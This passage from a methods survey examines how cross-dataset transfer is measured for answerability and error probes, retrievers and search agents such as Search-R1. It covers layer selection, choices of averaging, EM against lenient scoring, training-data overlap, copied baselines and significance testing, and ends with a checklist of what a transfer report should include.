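A probe's results depend on which layer of the model it uses. The main analysis used the layer of each model where probes had the highest average AUROC on their own datasets. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to the original four datasets changed the chosen layer in three of the six models, for instance from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. The change of layers alone widened the range of transfer scores between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 from 0.66–0.94 to 0.38–0.94.

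The choice of layer also changed the study's main verdict. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to conclude that the signal does not carry over between datasets if the probes' average AUROC on other datasets was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average on their own datasets. Four of the six models met this criterion with one common layer per model, and all six did when each probe used the layer that worked best on its own training dataset. The drop in average AUROC grew from 0.145 to 0.213 in Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.153 to 0.244 in Gemma 4 12B.

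The second method is the fairer test of zero-shot transfer. Choosing the common layer requires labelled examples from all the datasets, including the target, and a developer with a new benchmark has no labels for it. Reporting the best layer on the target would be even more optimistic.

A probe that ranks questions well can also be unreliable for deciding when to abstain. The researchers made the system abstain whenever the calibrated score from a probe trained on other kinds of question exceeded 0.5. For two of the models, the system abstained on 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Yet within each dataset, the scores ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones better than chance in seven of eight cases. In all four models tested this way, the probe did better than no abstention but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary.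 With Qwen3.5-9B, the system behaved correctly on 58.9% of questions with the probe, 63.6% with the instruction and 37.8% with neither.

### Probes that predict errors

Probes can also predict whether a model will answer a question wrongly, even when the question is answerable. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on activations from one layer of Gemma 3 4B, taken just before the model starts to answer. They used five extractive datasets with passages (SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SearchQA) and nine medical datasets without passages, ranging from exam questions to patient forums. The table shows average AUROC on the test data.

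| Training data | Tested on extractive datasets | Tested on medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.759 | 0.624 |
| One other dataset of the same kind | 0.709 | 0.558 |
| All other datasets of the same kind | 0.763 | 0.627 |
| The same, using 250 random activation values out of 2,560 | 0.788 | 0.678 |
| All datasets of the other kind | 0.4996 | 0.4889 |

The transfer gap with a single source is 0.051 AUROC on the extractive datasets and 0.066 on the medical ones. Because chance AUROC is 0.5, it makes more sense to compare the gap with the margin above chance. That margin shrinks by about a fifth between extractive datasets and by more than half between medical ones. Transfer also varies widely between pairs of datasets. A TriviaQA probe reached 0.834 on SearchQA, while a SQuAD probe reached only 0.526 on HotpotQA.

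Training on all the other datasets closed the gap, partly because the reference probes had only about 420 examples each. Using fewer activation values helped further, even when Jafar and colleagues chose them at random. With 2,560 values and so few examples, a probe can easily learn a dataset's topic or style instead of signs of error. Choosing the 250 values that best separated errors from correct answers in training raised the extractive score to 0.807.

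None of this helped probes transfer between the two kinds of question answering, where scores were at chance on average but varied by target. Probes trained on the medical datasets scored 0.579 on HotpotQA and 0.357 on SearchQA. In the other direction, the highest score was 0.739, on a medical dataset with only eight errors among its 130 test questions.

Jafar and colleagues also tried CORAL, an alignment method that needs target questions but no labels. It multiplies the source activations by C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2), where C_S and C_T are the source and target covariance matrices, so that the source activations vary together in the same way as the target's. In transfer between extractive and medical question answering, CORAL lowered average AUROC to 0.460 on the extractive datasets and 0.476 on the medical ones. Between datasets of the same kind, the effect was mixed. With selected activation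 values, CORAL raised the medical average from 0.657 to 0.691, mostly because of one patient-forum dataset, and lowered the extractive average from 0.807 to 0.793. Matching covariances can't help if the same activations go with errors in one task and correct answers in the other.

The two tasks differ in several ways, so the results don't identify the cause. The extractive questions come with a passage, and the topics differ. An extractive answer counts as an error if its F1 is below 0.5 and it is not an exact match, while another language model grades the medical answers. The experiments also cover only one model and one layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for correct answers that were moved between datasets kept 81% of their advantage over guessing the more common label in a Llama model, but on average kept none in Gemma and Qwen models.

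### Shared definitions and changing labels

HALT's verifier checks whether a sentence supports a claim, which means the same thing on both of its benchmarks. A person could make this judgment from the verifier's input alone. "Unanswerable" has no fixed meaning across benchmarks, and the label "wrong" depends on the model that gave the answer and on the grading rule. Moving a probe for either label to a new benchmark can therefore involve a concept shift.

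Kamath and colleagues showed in 2020 that detecting wrong answers and detecting unanswerable questions can be different tasks. A SQuAD reader's confidence helps predict whether its answer is wrong, so they used it to find unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Exact match was 53.1 with MaxProb and 54.0 with the calibrator, only slightly above the 48.9 from always choosing the more common label. Training the reader on unanswerable questions also did not noticeably improve its confidence estimates on unfamiliar datasets.

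A shared definition makes transfer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The SQuAD error probe scored near chance on HotpotQA although both datasets used the same grading rule. Some unanswerability probes transferred well between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 although the questions were unanswerable for different reasons. Besides sharing a definition, HALT's two benchmarks both use Wikipedia, and Roh and Han labelled them by the same procedure.

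Researchers can sometimes redesign the label to remove patterns specific to one dataset. A probe trained to label answers "correct" or "wrong" may rely on features such as length, which can correlate with correctness on one benchmark but not another. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the word correctly describes the answer. Every kind of answer appears equally often with each word, so length or style alone can't predict the label.

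Probes trained on TriviaQA for three small models had an average AUROC of 0.71 with the new labels and 0.65 with ordinary ones on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting false answers. On PopQA, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. The new labels did better in five of the six comparisons, but the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

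The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, where the new labels scored 0.573 and the ordinary ones 0.585. Models ask for clarification much more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA because PopQA's names are obscure and ambiguous, and the grading script marks every such request as wrong.

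## How cross-dataset results are measured and reported

Researchers present cross-dataset results in four main formats. Only the full matrix, which reports a score for every pairing of training and test datasets, always includes the score of a component trained on the target dataset. The other three often omit that score, which leaves the transfer gap unknown.

### Four formats

For a full matrix, researchers train one copy of a component on each dataset and test every copy on every dataset, as Talmor and Berant did with BERT readers. The diagonal scores, where source and target are the same, serve as the target-trained references. Comparing every other score with the diagonal gives a drop, a transfer gap and a relative loss. A full matrix takes a lot of computation, though. One for the seven benchmarks researchers use for search agents would take seven training runs and 49 tests, and Bamboogle,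 one of the seven, has only 125 questions, too few to train on.

Most work on retrievers and search agents trains on one source dataset, or one fixed mixture of sources, and tests on many targets. This takes a single training run and allows comparisons between components, or with an untrained method such as BM25. Without reference scores, a low score on one target can result from either a hard target or poor transfer.

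In leave-one-dataset-out tests, researchers train on all the datasets but one and test on the one they held back. Six and colleagues did this for routers that choose a retriever. The score shows how a component trained on all the other datasets does on a new one, but it depends on the collection, since the test is easier when a training dataset closely resembles the held-back one. Researchers usually compare the result with a component trained on all the datasets, including the held-back one, rather than with one trained on the held-back dataset alone.

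In the simplest format, researchers train and test on one benchmark and add a column for the score on a second. Nguyen did this for a routing classifier trained on MMLU-Pro. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.546, close enough to chance to show failure without a reference score, but a middling score would have been hard to interpret. A result on one extra target is also weak evidence about others, since Bacellar's router gained 5.3 points on MuSiQue but only 1.1 on HotpotQA.

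| Format | Example | Training runs for seven benchmarks | Tests | Target-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | Talmor and Berant, readers | 7 | 49 | yes |
| One source, many targets | Thakur and colleagues, retrievers | 1 | 7 | no |
| Leave one dataset out | Six and colleagues, routers | 8 | 14 | only a version trained on all the datasets |
| Single extra column | Nguyen, routing classifier | 1 | 2 | no |

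### One agent, several averages

When a component is tested on many target benchmarks, researchers usually also report an average, and the choice of average can change the conclusion. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran Search-R1 with a 3-billion-parameter model, training it on Natural Questions and HotpotQA as usual.

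| Benchmark | In training? | Questions | Share of all questions | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | yes | 3,610 | 7.0% | 47.2 |
| TriviaQA | no | 11,313 | 21.9% | 62.7 |
| PopQA | no | 14,267 | 27.6% | 40.3 |
| HotpotQA | yes | 7,405 | 14.3% | 36.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | no | 12,576 | 24.3% | 34.9 |
| MuSiQue | no | 2,417 | 4.7% | 12.1 |
| Bamboogle | no | 125 | 0.2% | 28.0 |

The unweighted mean of the seven scores is 37.4, and the mean for the five unseen benchmarks is 35.6. Weighting each score by its benchmark's number of questions, 51,713 in total, gives a mean of about 42.5.

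| Average | All seven | Two training benchmarks | Five unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 37.4 | 41.8 | 35.6 |
| Weighted by questions | 42.5 | 39.9 | 43.1 |

The agent's mean score is 6.2 points lower on unseen benchmarks than on its training benchmarks when every benchmark counts equally. When benchmarks are weighted by their number of questions, it is 3.2 points higher, because TriviaQA and PopQA supply most of the unseen questions and the agent scores fairly well on both. These differences mostly reflect how hard the benchmarks are and how many questions they contain, so neither measures transfer.

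In a plain mean of benchmark scores, each Bamboogle question counts about 90 times as much as a TriviaQA question. This weighting can decide which method ranks first. Liu and colleagues report an average of 42.1 for GiGPO, another method for training search agents, 4.7 points above Search-R1. GiGPO scored 64.1 on Bamboogle and Search-R1 scored 28.0, a difference of about 45 questions. On the other six benchmarks, Search-R1 has the higher mean, 38.9 to 38.4.

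### Published scores for Search-R1

Several papers give scores for Search-R1 on these seven benchmarks, and the averages range from 33.6 to 54.2.

| Listed by | Model size | Search | Scoring | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 billion | local Wikipedia | EM | 39.7 | 33.1 | 56.5 | 39.1 | 31.0 | 12.4 | 23.2 | 33.6 |
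| Liu and colleagues | 3 billion | local Wikipedia | EM | 47.2 | 36.4 | 62.7 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 12.1 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | local Wikipedia | EM | 42.9 | 38.6 | 62.3 | 42.7 | 34.6 | 16.1 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 billion | local Wikipedia | EM | 49.6 | 45.7 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 46.1 | 19.6 | 47.2 | 46.3 |
| Coelho and colleagues | 7 billion | probably live web | language-model judge | 60.0 | 63.0 | 76.2 | 47.0 | 47.9 | 27.5 | 57.6 | 54.2 |

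Model size explains part of the range. In the scores that Wang and colleagues list, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters adds 6.0 points. The 30-billion-parameter model scores higher still, but it comes from a newer model family, and Liu and colleagues trained it with a different algorithm.

The two 3-billion-parameter rows differ by 3.8 points, although they share the base model, retriever, Wikipedia copy, number of passages per search and scoring. Most of the difference is on Natural Questions (7.5 points) and TriviaQA (6.2 points). The search interface may be one cause. Liu and colleagues let the agent make up to two structured search calls per turn for up to five turns, while Wang and colleagues' agent writes its queries between text markers. No experiment has compared the two interfaces. The one training setting that Liu and colleagues varied had a smaller effect. Holding the model closer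 to its starting point during training changed the average from 37.4 to 36.6. Wang and colleagues report two average EM scores for their 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, 33.6 in their main comparison and 36.0 in an analysis of its search behavior, perhaps because the two come from different runs.

The two rows for 7 billion parameters differ by 14.6 points. Coelho and colleagues took their Search-R1 scores from an evaluation of another agent, BehaviorPrime. They followed the same evaluation setup for their own agents, which searched the live web, and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers. Because the judge and probably the search engine both changed, their effects can't be separated from this table. A constant correction wouldn't work either, since the difference is 4.3 points on PopQA and 24.4 on HotpotQA.

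### What exact match credits to training

The scoring method also affects how much source training seems to help on a target benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter model with search before and after Search-R1's training. They measured EM, a lenient score that counts an answer as correct if it contains a reference answer, and how often the retrieved passages contained a reference answer. The lenient scores below are calculated from two other figures they report for each benchmark.

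| Benchmark | EM before | EM after | Lenient before | Lenient after | Answer retrieved, before | Answer retrieved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 16.2 | 47.2 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| TriviaQA | 25.8 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 60.2 | 73.6 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| HotpotQA | 12.4 | 36.4 | 28.5 | 38.1 | 42.3 | 46.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10.7 | 34.9 | 37.5 | 37.3 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
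| MuSiQue | 4.2 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 19.2 |
| Mean | 14.0 | 37.4 | 31.7 | 39.3 | 43.0 | 45.8 |

Training raised average EM by 23.4 points but the average lenient score by only 7.6. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, EM more than tripled while the lenient score did not change, so the agent seems to have learned mainly how to word its answers. The lenient score probably overstates the untrained model's accuracy somewhat, because a long answer that names both candidates in a comparison question contains the right one.

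The agent's searches improved on the two unseen single-hop benchmarks but not on the three unseen multi-hop ones. On Bamboogle, it retrieved the answer much less often after training, although its EM more than doubled, so more of its correct answers must have come from memory or guessing. Reporting only EM would make such gains look like transferred search skill. The retrieval measure misses answers such as "yes" that passages imply without stating, which matters most on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

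### What "zero-shot" leaves out

A zero-shot label depends on an accurate record of the training data. The main attempt to keep such records for retrievers is MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and other tasks. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how it works. Developers who submit a model list its training datasets, and MTEB computes a zero-shot score

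z = 1 − n_train / n_total

where n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is how many of them the model trained on. A retriever that trained on Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and CQADupStack would have z = 1 − 4/14, or 71%, on the 14 public BEIR datasets. The retriever E5-Mistral scores 95% on the English version of MTEB.

MTEB's first leaderboard filter showed only models that had a zero-shot score of 100% or unknown training data. It therefore excluded models whose developers disclosed even one overlapping dataset, but kept those whose developers disclosed nothing. After users objected, the maintainers replaced it with a filter that shows the degree of overlap. According to Chung and colleagues, the highest-ranking models on the older English benchmark got their scores by training on benchmark tasks, and some lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar data.

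The score is coarse, as Chung and colleagues say, because it counts a dataset the same way whether a developer used a thousand of its examples or all of them. It also ignores how closely a test dataset resembles the training data. In *Resources for Brewing BEIR*, Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2023) point out that every trained retriever they tested had trained on MS MARCO and gained a lot over BM25 on Natural Questions. Earlier work had found that scores on a test set built from MS MARCO track scores on Natural Questions more closely than scores on any other BEIR dataset. Kamalloo and colleagues suspect that the gains are partly an artefact of this resemblance, although Natural Questions was formally unseen.

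Developers may also not know about an overlap, because general language models learn from large crawls of the web, which can include benchmark questions and pages that discuss them. This kind of overlap does not appear in a list of fine-tuning datasets.

Overlap between a benchmark's own training and test questions causes a different error. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021) found that 60% to 70% of test answers in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions also appear in the training set, and that about 30% of test questions have a near-duplicate there.

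Such duplicates help the target-trained reference but not a component trained elsewhere, so they enlarge the transfer gap. Suppose 30% of a target's test questions have duplicates in its training set. A reference reader answers 70% of those correctly and 40% of the rest, for a total of 49%. A transferred reader that answers 40% of all the questions correctly has a transfer gap of 9 points, even though it matches the reference on questions that require more than memory. Researchers would need to score the two kinds of question separately to find out how much of a gap comes from duplicates.

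### Does known overlap make scores fragile?

*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) provides some evidence against the idea that rewording a test hurts models that trained on the benchmark more than models that never saw it, as might happen if that training explained their high scores. Frank and Afli tested 16 embedding models on 32 datasets after a language model had rewritten the inputs in eight ways, including paraphrase, summary, expansion and translation. For retrieval tests, it rewrote only the queries.

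Researchers checked MTEB's records for known training overlap between each model and English dataset. Rewriting the datasets lowered scores by an average of 8.84 points for the 157 model-dataset pairs without known overlap and 8.35 points for the 33 pairs with it, so models known to have trained on a dataset did not lose more on average.

This is weak evidence that overlap is harmless. The records had no overlap status for 19 of the 209 pairs and cover only overlap that developers disclosed. The two groups also contain different models and datasets. Translation caused the largest drops, especially for models trained only in English, so an effect of overlap could be hidden if one group contains a larger share of these models. A more basic problem is that training on a dataset can teach a model its labelling rule, for example that duplicate questions count as relevant. This rule still applies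 after paraphrasing, so the model's score could be inflated both before and after rewriting. Testing this would require two copies of one model, only one of them trained on the dataset.

### Copied baselines and rebuilt ones

A comparison can also mislead if its baselines come from other people's experiments. Wang and colleagues reported that their two-stage training method, DeSA, averaged 36.3 with a 3-billion-parameter model, 2.7 points above Search-R1's 33.6. Liu and colleagues list the same seven scores for DeSA beside their own rerun of Search-R1, which averaged 37.4. DeSA ranks above Search-R1 in the first table and below it in the second, and nobody has run both in the newer setup. The two Search-R1 averages differ by 3.8 points, which is more than the 2.7-point lead Wang and colleagues reported for DeSA.

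Kamalloo and colleagues found the same habit in work on retrievers, where researchers copied BEIR scores from earlier papers and many reported results on only 11 to 15 of the 18 datasets. Their own results for BM25 and the dense retriever Contriever illustrate that the choice of datasets matters.

| nDCG@10 | Contriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 datasets | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| Without TREC-COVID, BioASQ, Signal-1M and Touché-2020 | 0.471 | 0.422 |
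| Without Natural Questions, FiQA, DBPedia and Quora | 0.425 | 0.432 |

Leaving out four datasets on which Contriever is weak more than doubles its average lead over BM25, while leaving out four on which it is strong puts BM25 ahead. Even the full average can hide differences on individual datasets. uniCOIL, which learns a weight for each word, averages 0.428 against BM25's 0.429, but it is better on nine datasets and worse on the other nine.

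The BM25 baseline's score also varies with its setup. It averages 0.429 with titles and text in separate fields, 0.424 with both in a single field, and 0.404 after BERT's word splitting. The dense retriever TAS-B averages 0.414 if it encodes only the start of each document and 0.424 if it encodes overlapping windows of eight sentences. Depending on these choices, TAS-B can score above, level with or below BM25.

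To make such choices consistent, Kamalloo and colleagues published five retrievers, including BM25, that anyone can run on BEIR by copying a command from a web page. Their leaderboard accepts ranked lists of documents and computes the scores itself. MTEB has also replaced self-reported scores with a central collection of results and a reference implementation for each model. This change exposed setup errors that could be mistaken for poor transfer. For example, the BGE retrievers expect a fixed instruction before each query, and they scored far below their published results until MTEB supported that instruction.

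Simple baselines are sometimes missing altogether, as the rule of always adding the retrieved sentence is from Bacellar's results on MuSiQue.

### Choices made with target labels

Researchers who do not train on a target dataset can still use its labels to choose among versions of a component. For example, one study of probes for unanswerable questions picked a single layer per model based on results from all its datasets. Wang and colleagues compared three reward designs for DeSA on seven test benchmarks, five of which were supposed to be unseen, and recommended the design with the highest average score (36.3, against 35.4 and 34.7).

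Liu and colleagues' results show how much such choices can matter. Their method, GCA, slightly raises the credit for searches that find the answer and lowers it for redundant ones. Across 12 settings, its average over the seven benchmarks ranged from 36.9 to 43.7. Their headline result uses a setting that scored 43.1, not the best of the 12. They also let an automatic procedure choose how much credit to shift, using only a 1% sample of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. That version averaged 41.5 on the five unseen benchmarks, almost the same as the 41.7 for the hand-chosen settings, so GCA's gain on these targets does not depend on target labels.

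### Chance

A transfer score varies by chance with both the sample of test questions and the training run. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error from sampling questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Search-R1's 28.0 on Bamboogle, this is 4.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 20 to 36. On TriviaQA, the interval extends less than 1 point on either side of the score.

Measuring variation between training runs requires several runs. Over three runs of GCA, the standard deviation was 3.7 points on Bamboogle and between 0.3 and 0.8 points on the other six benchmarks. Liu and colleagues do not report a standard deviation for Search-R1, so the uncertainty in the difference between the two methods is unknown.

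A standard test that treats each benchmark as one observation can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with only five unseen benchmarks, however large the differences between two agents are. If the agents were equally good, one of them would still win on all five with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With seven benchmarks, that probability falls to 0.016. Researchers with only five need to test on the questions within each benchmark or train several copies of the agents.

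With more datasets, such tests become useful but need a correction for the number of comparisons. Frank and Afli averaged three runs for each dataset, because repeated runs on one dataset are not independent evidence. They then tested each of their eight kinds of rewriting across datasets. Under Holm's correction, the smallest of the eight p-values has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on. All eight kinds of rewriting lowered scores significantly on the 19 English datasets, but only three changed them significantly on the 13 multilingual ones.

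### Predictions in place of tests

Some authors suggest that their methods may transfer to settings they have not tested. Wang and colleagues write that the principle behind DeSA could also work for code generation and long documents, but leave this to future work. When Liu and colleagues included DeSA in their comparison a year later, they used its published scores on the same seven benchmarks, so they did not test this either. They expect their own method to transfer to agents whose intermediate steps can be checked in other ways, but list live web search and other model families as untested. A summary of the evidence should treat such statements as hypotheses rather than results.

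### The minimum report

A report of zero-shot transfer needs at least the following.

1. **The target-trained reference for each target, or a note that none exists.** The SQuAD reader's score dropped by 46.2 points on NewsQA, but only 14.2 of them were a transfer gap.
2. **The score and number of questions for every benchmark, with training benchmarks kept apart from unseen ones.** One set of Search-R1 scores puts unseen benchmarks either 6.2 points below the training benchmarks or 3.2 above them.
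3. **Every dataset in the collection.** Two selections of 14 BEIR datasets put Contriever and BM25 in opposite orders.
4. **Model size, search engine, corpus, search limit and scoring method.** Published averages for Search-R1 differ by more than 20 points.
5. **A second score that ignores answer format.** Search-R1's training added 23.4 points in EM and 7.6 in the lenient score.
6. **Baselines rerun in the same setup, including a simple untrained one.** DeSA is ahead of the older Search-R1 scores and behind the rerun.
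7. **The training datasets, with "unknown" as its own category.** MTEB's first filter treated undisclosed training data as if it were clean.
8. **Every choice made with target labels.** The choice of layer changed the verdict on whether probes for unanswerable questions transfer.
9. **The number of training runs, and an interval for each small benchmark.** About 45 Bamboogle questions account for GiGPO's entire lead over Search-R1.
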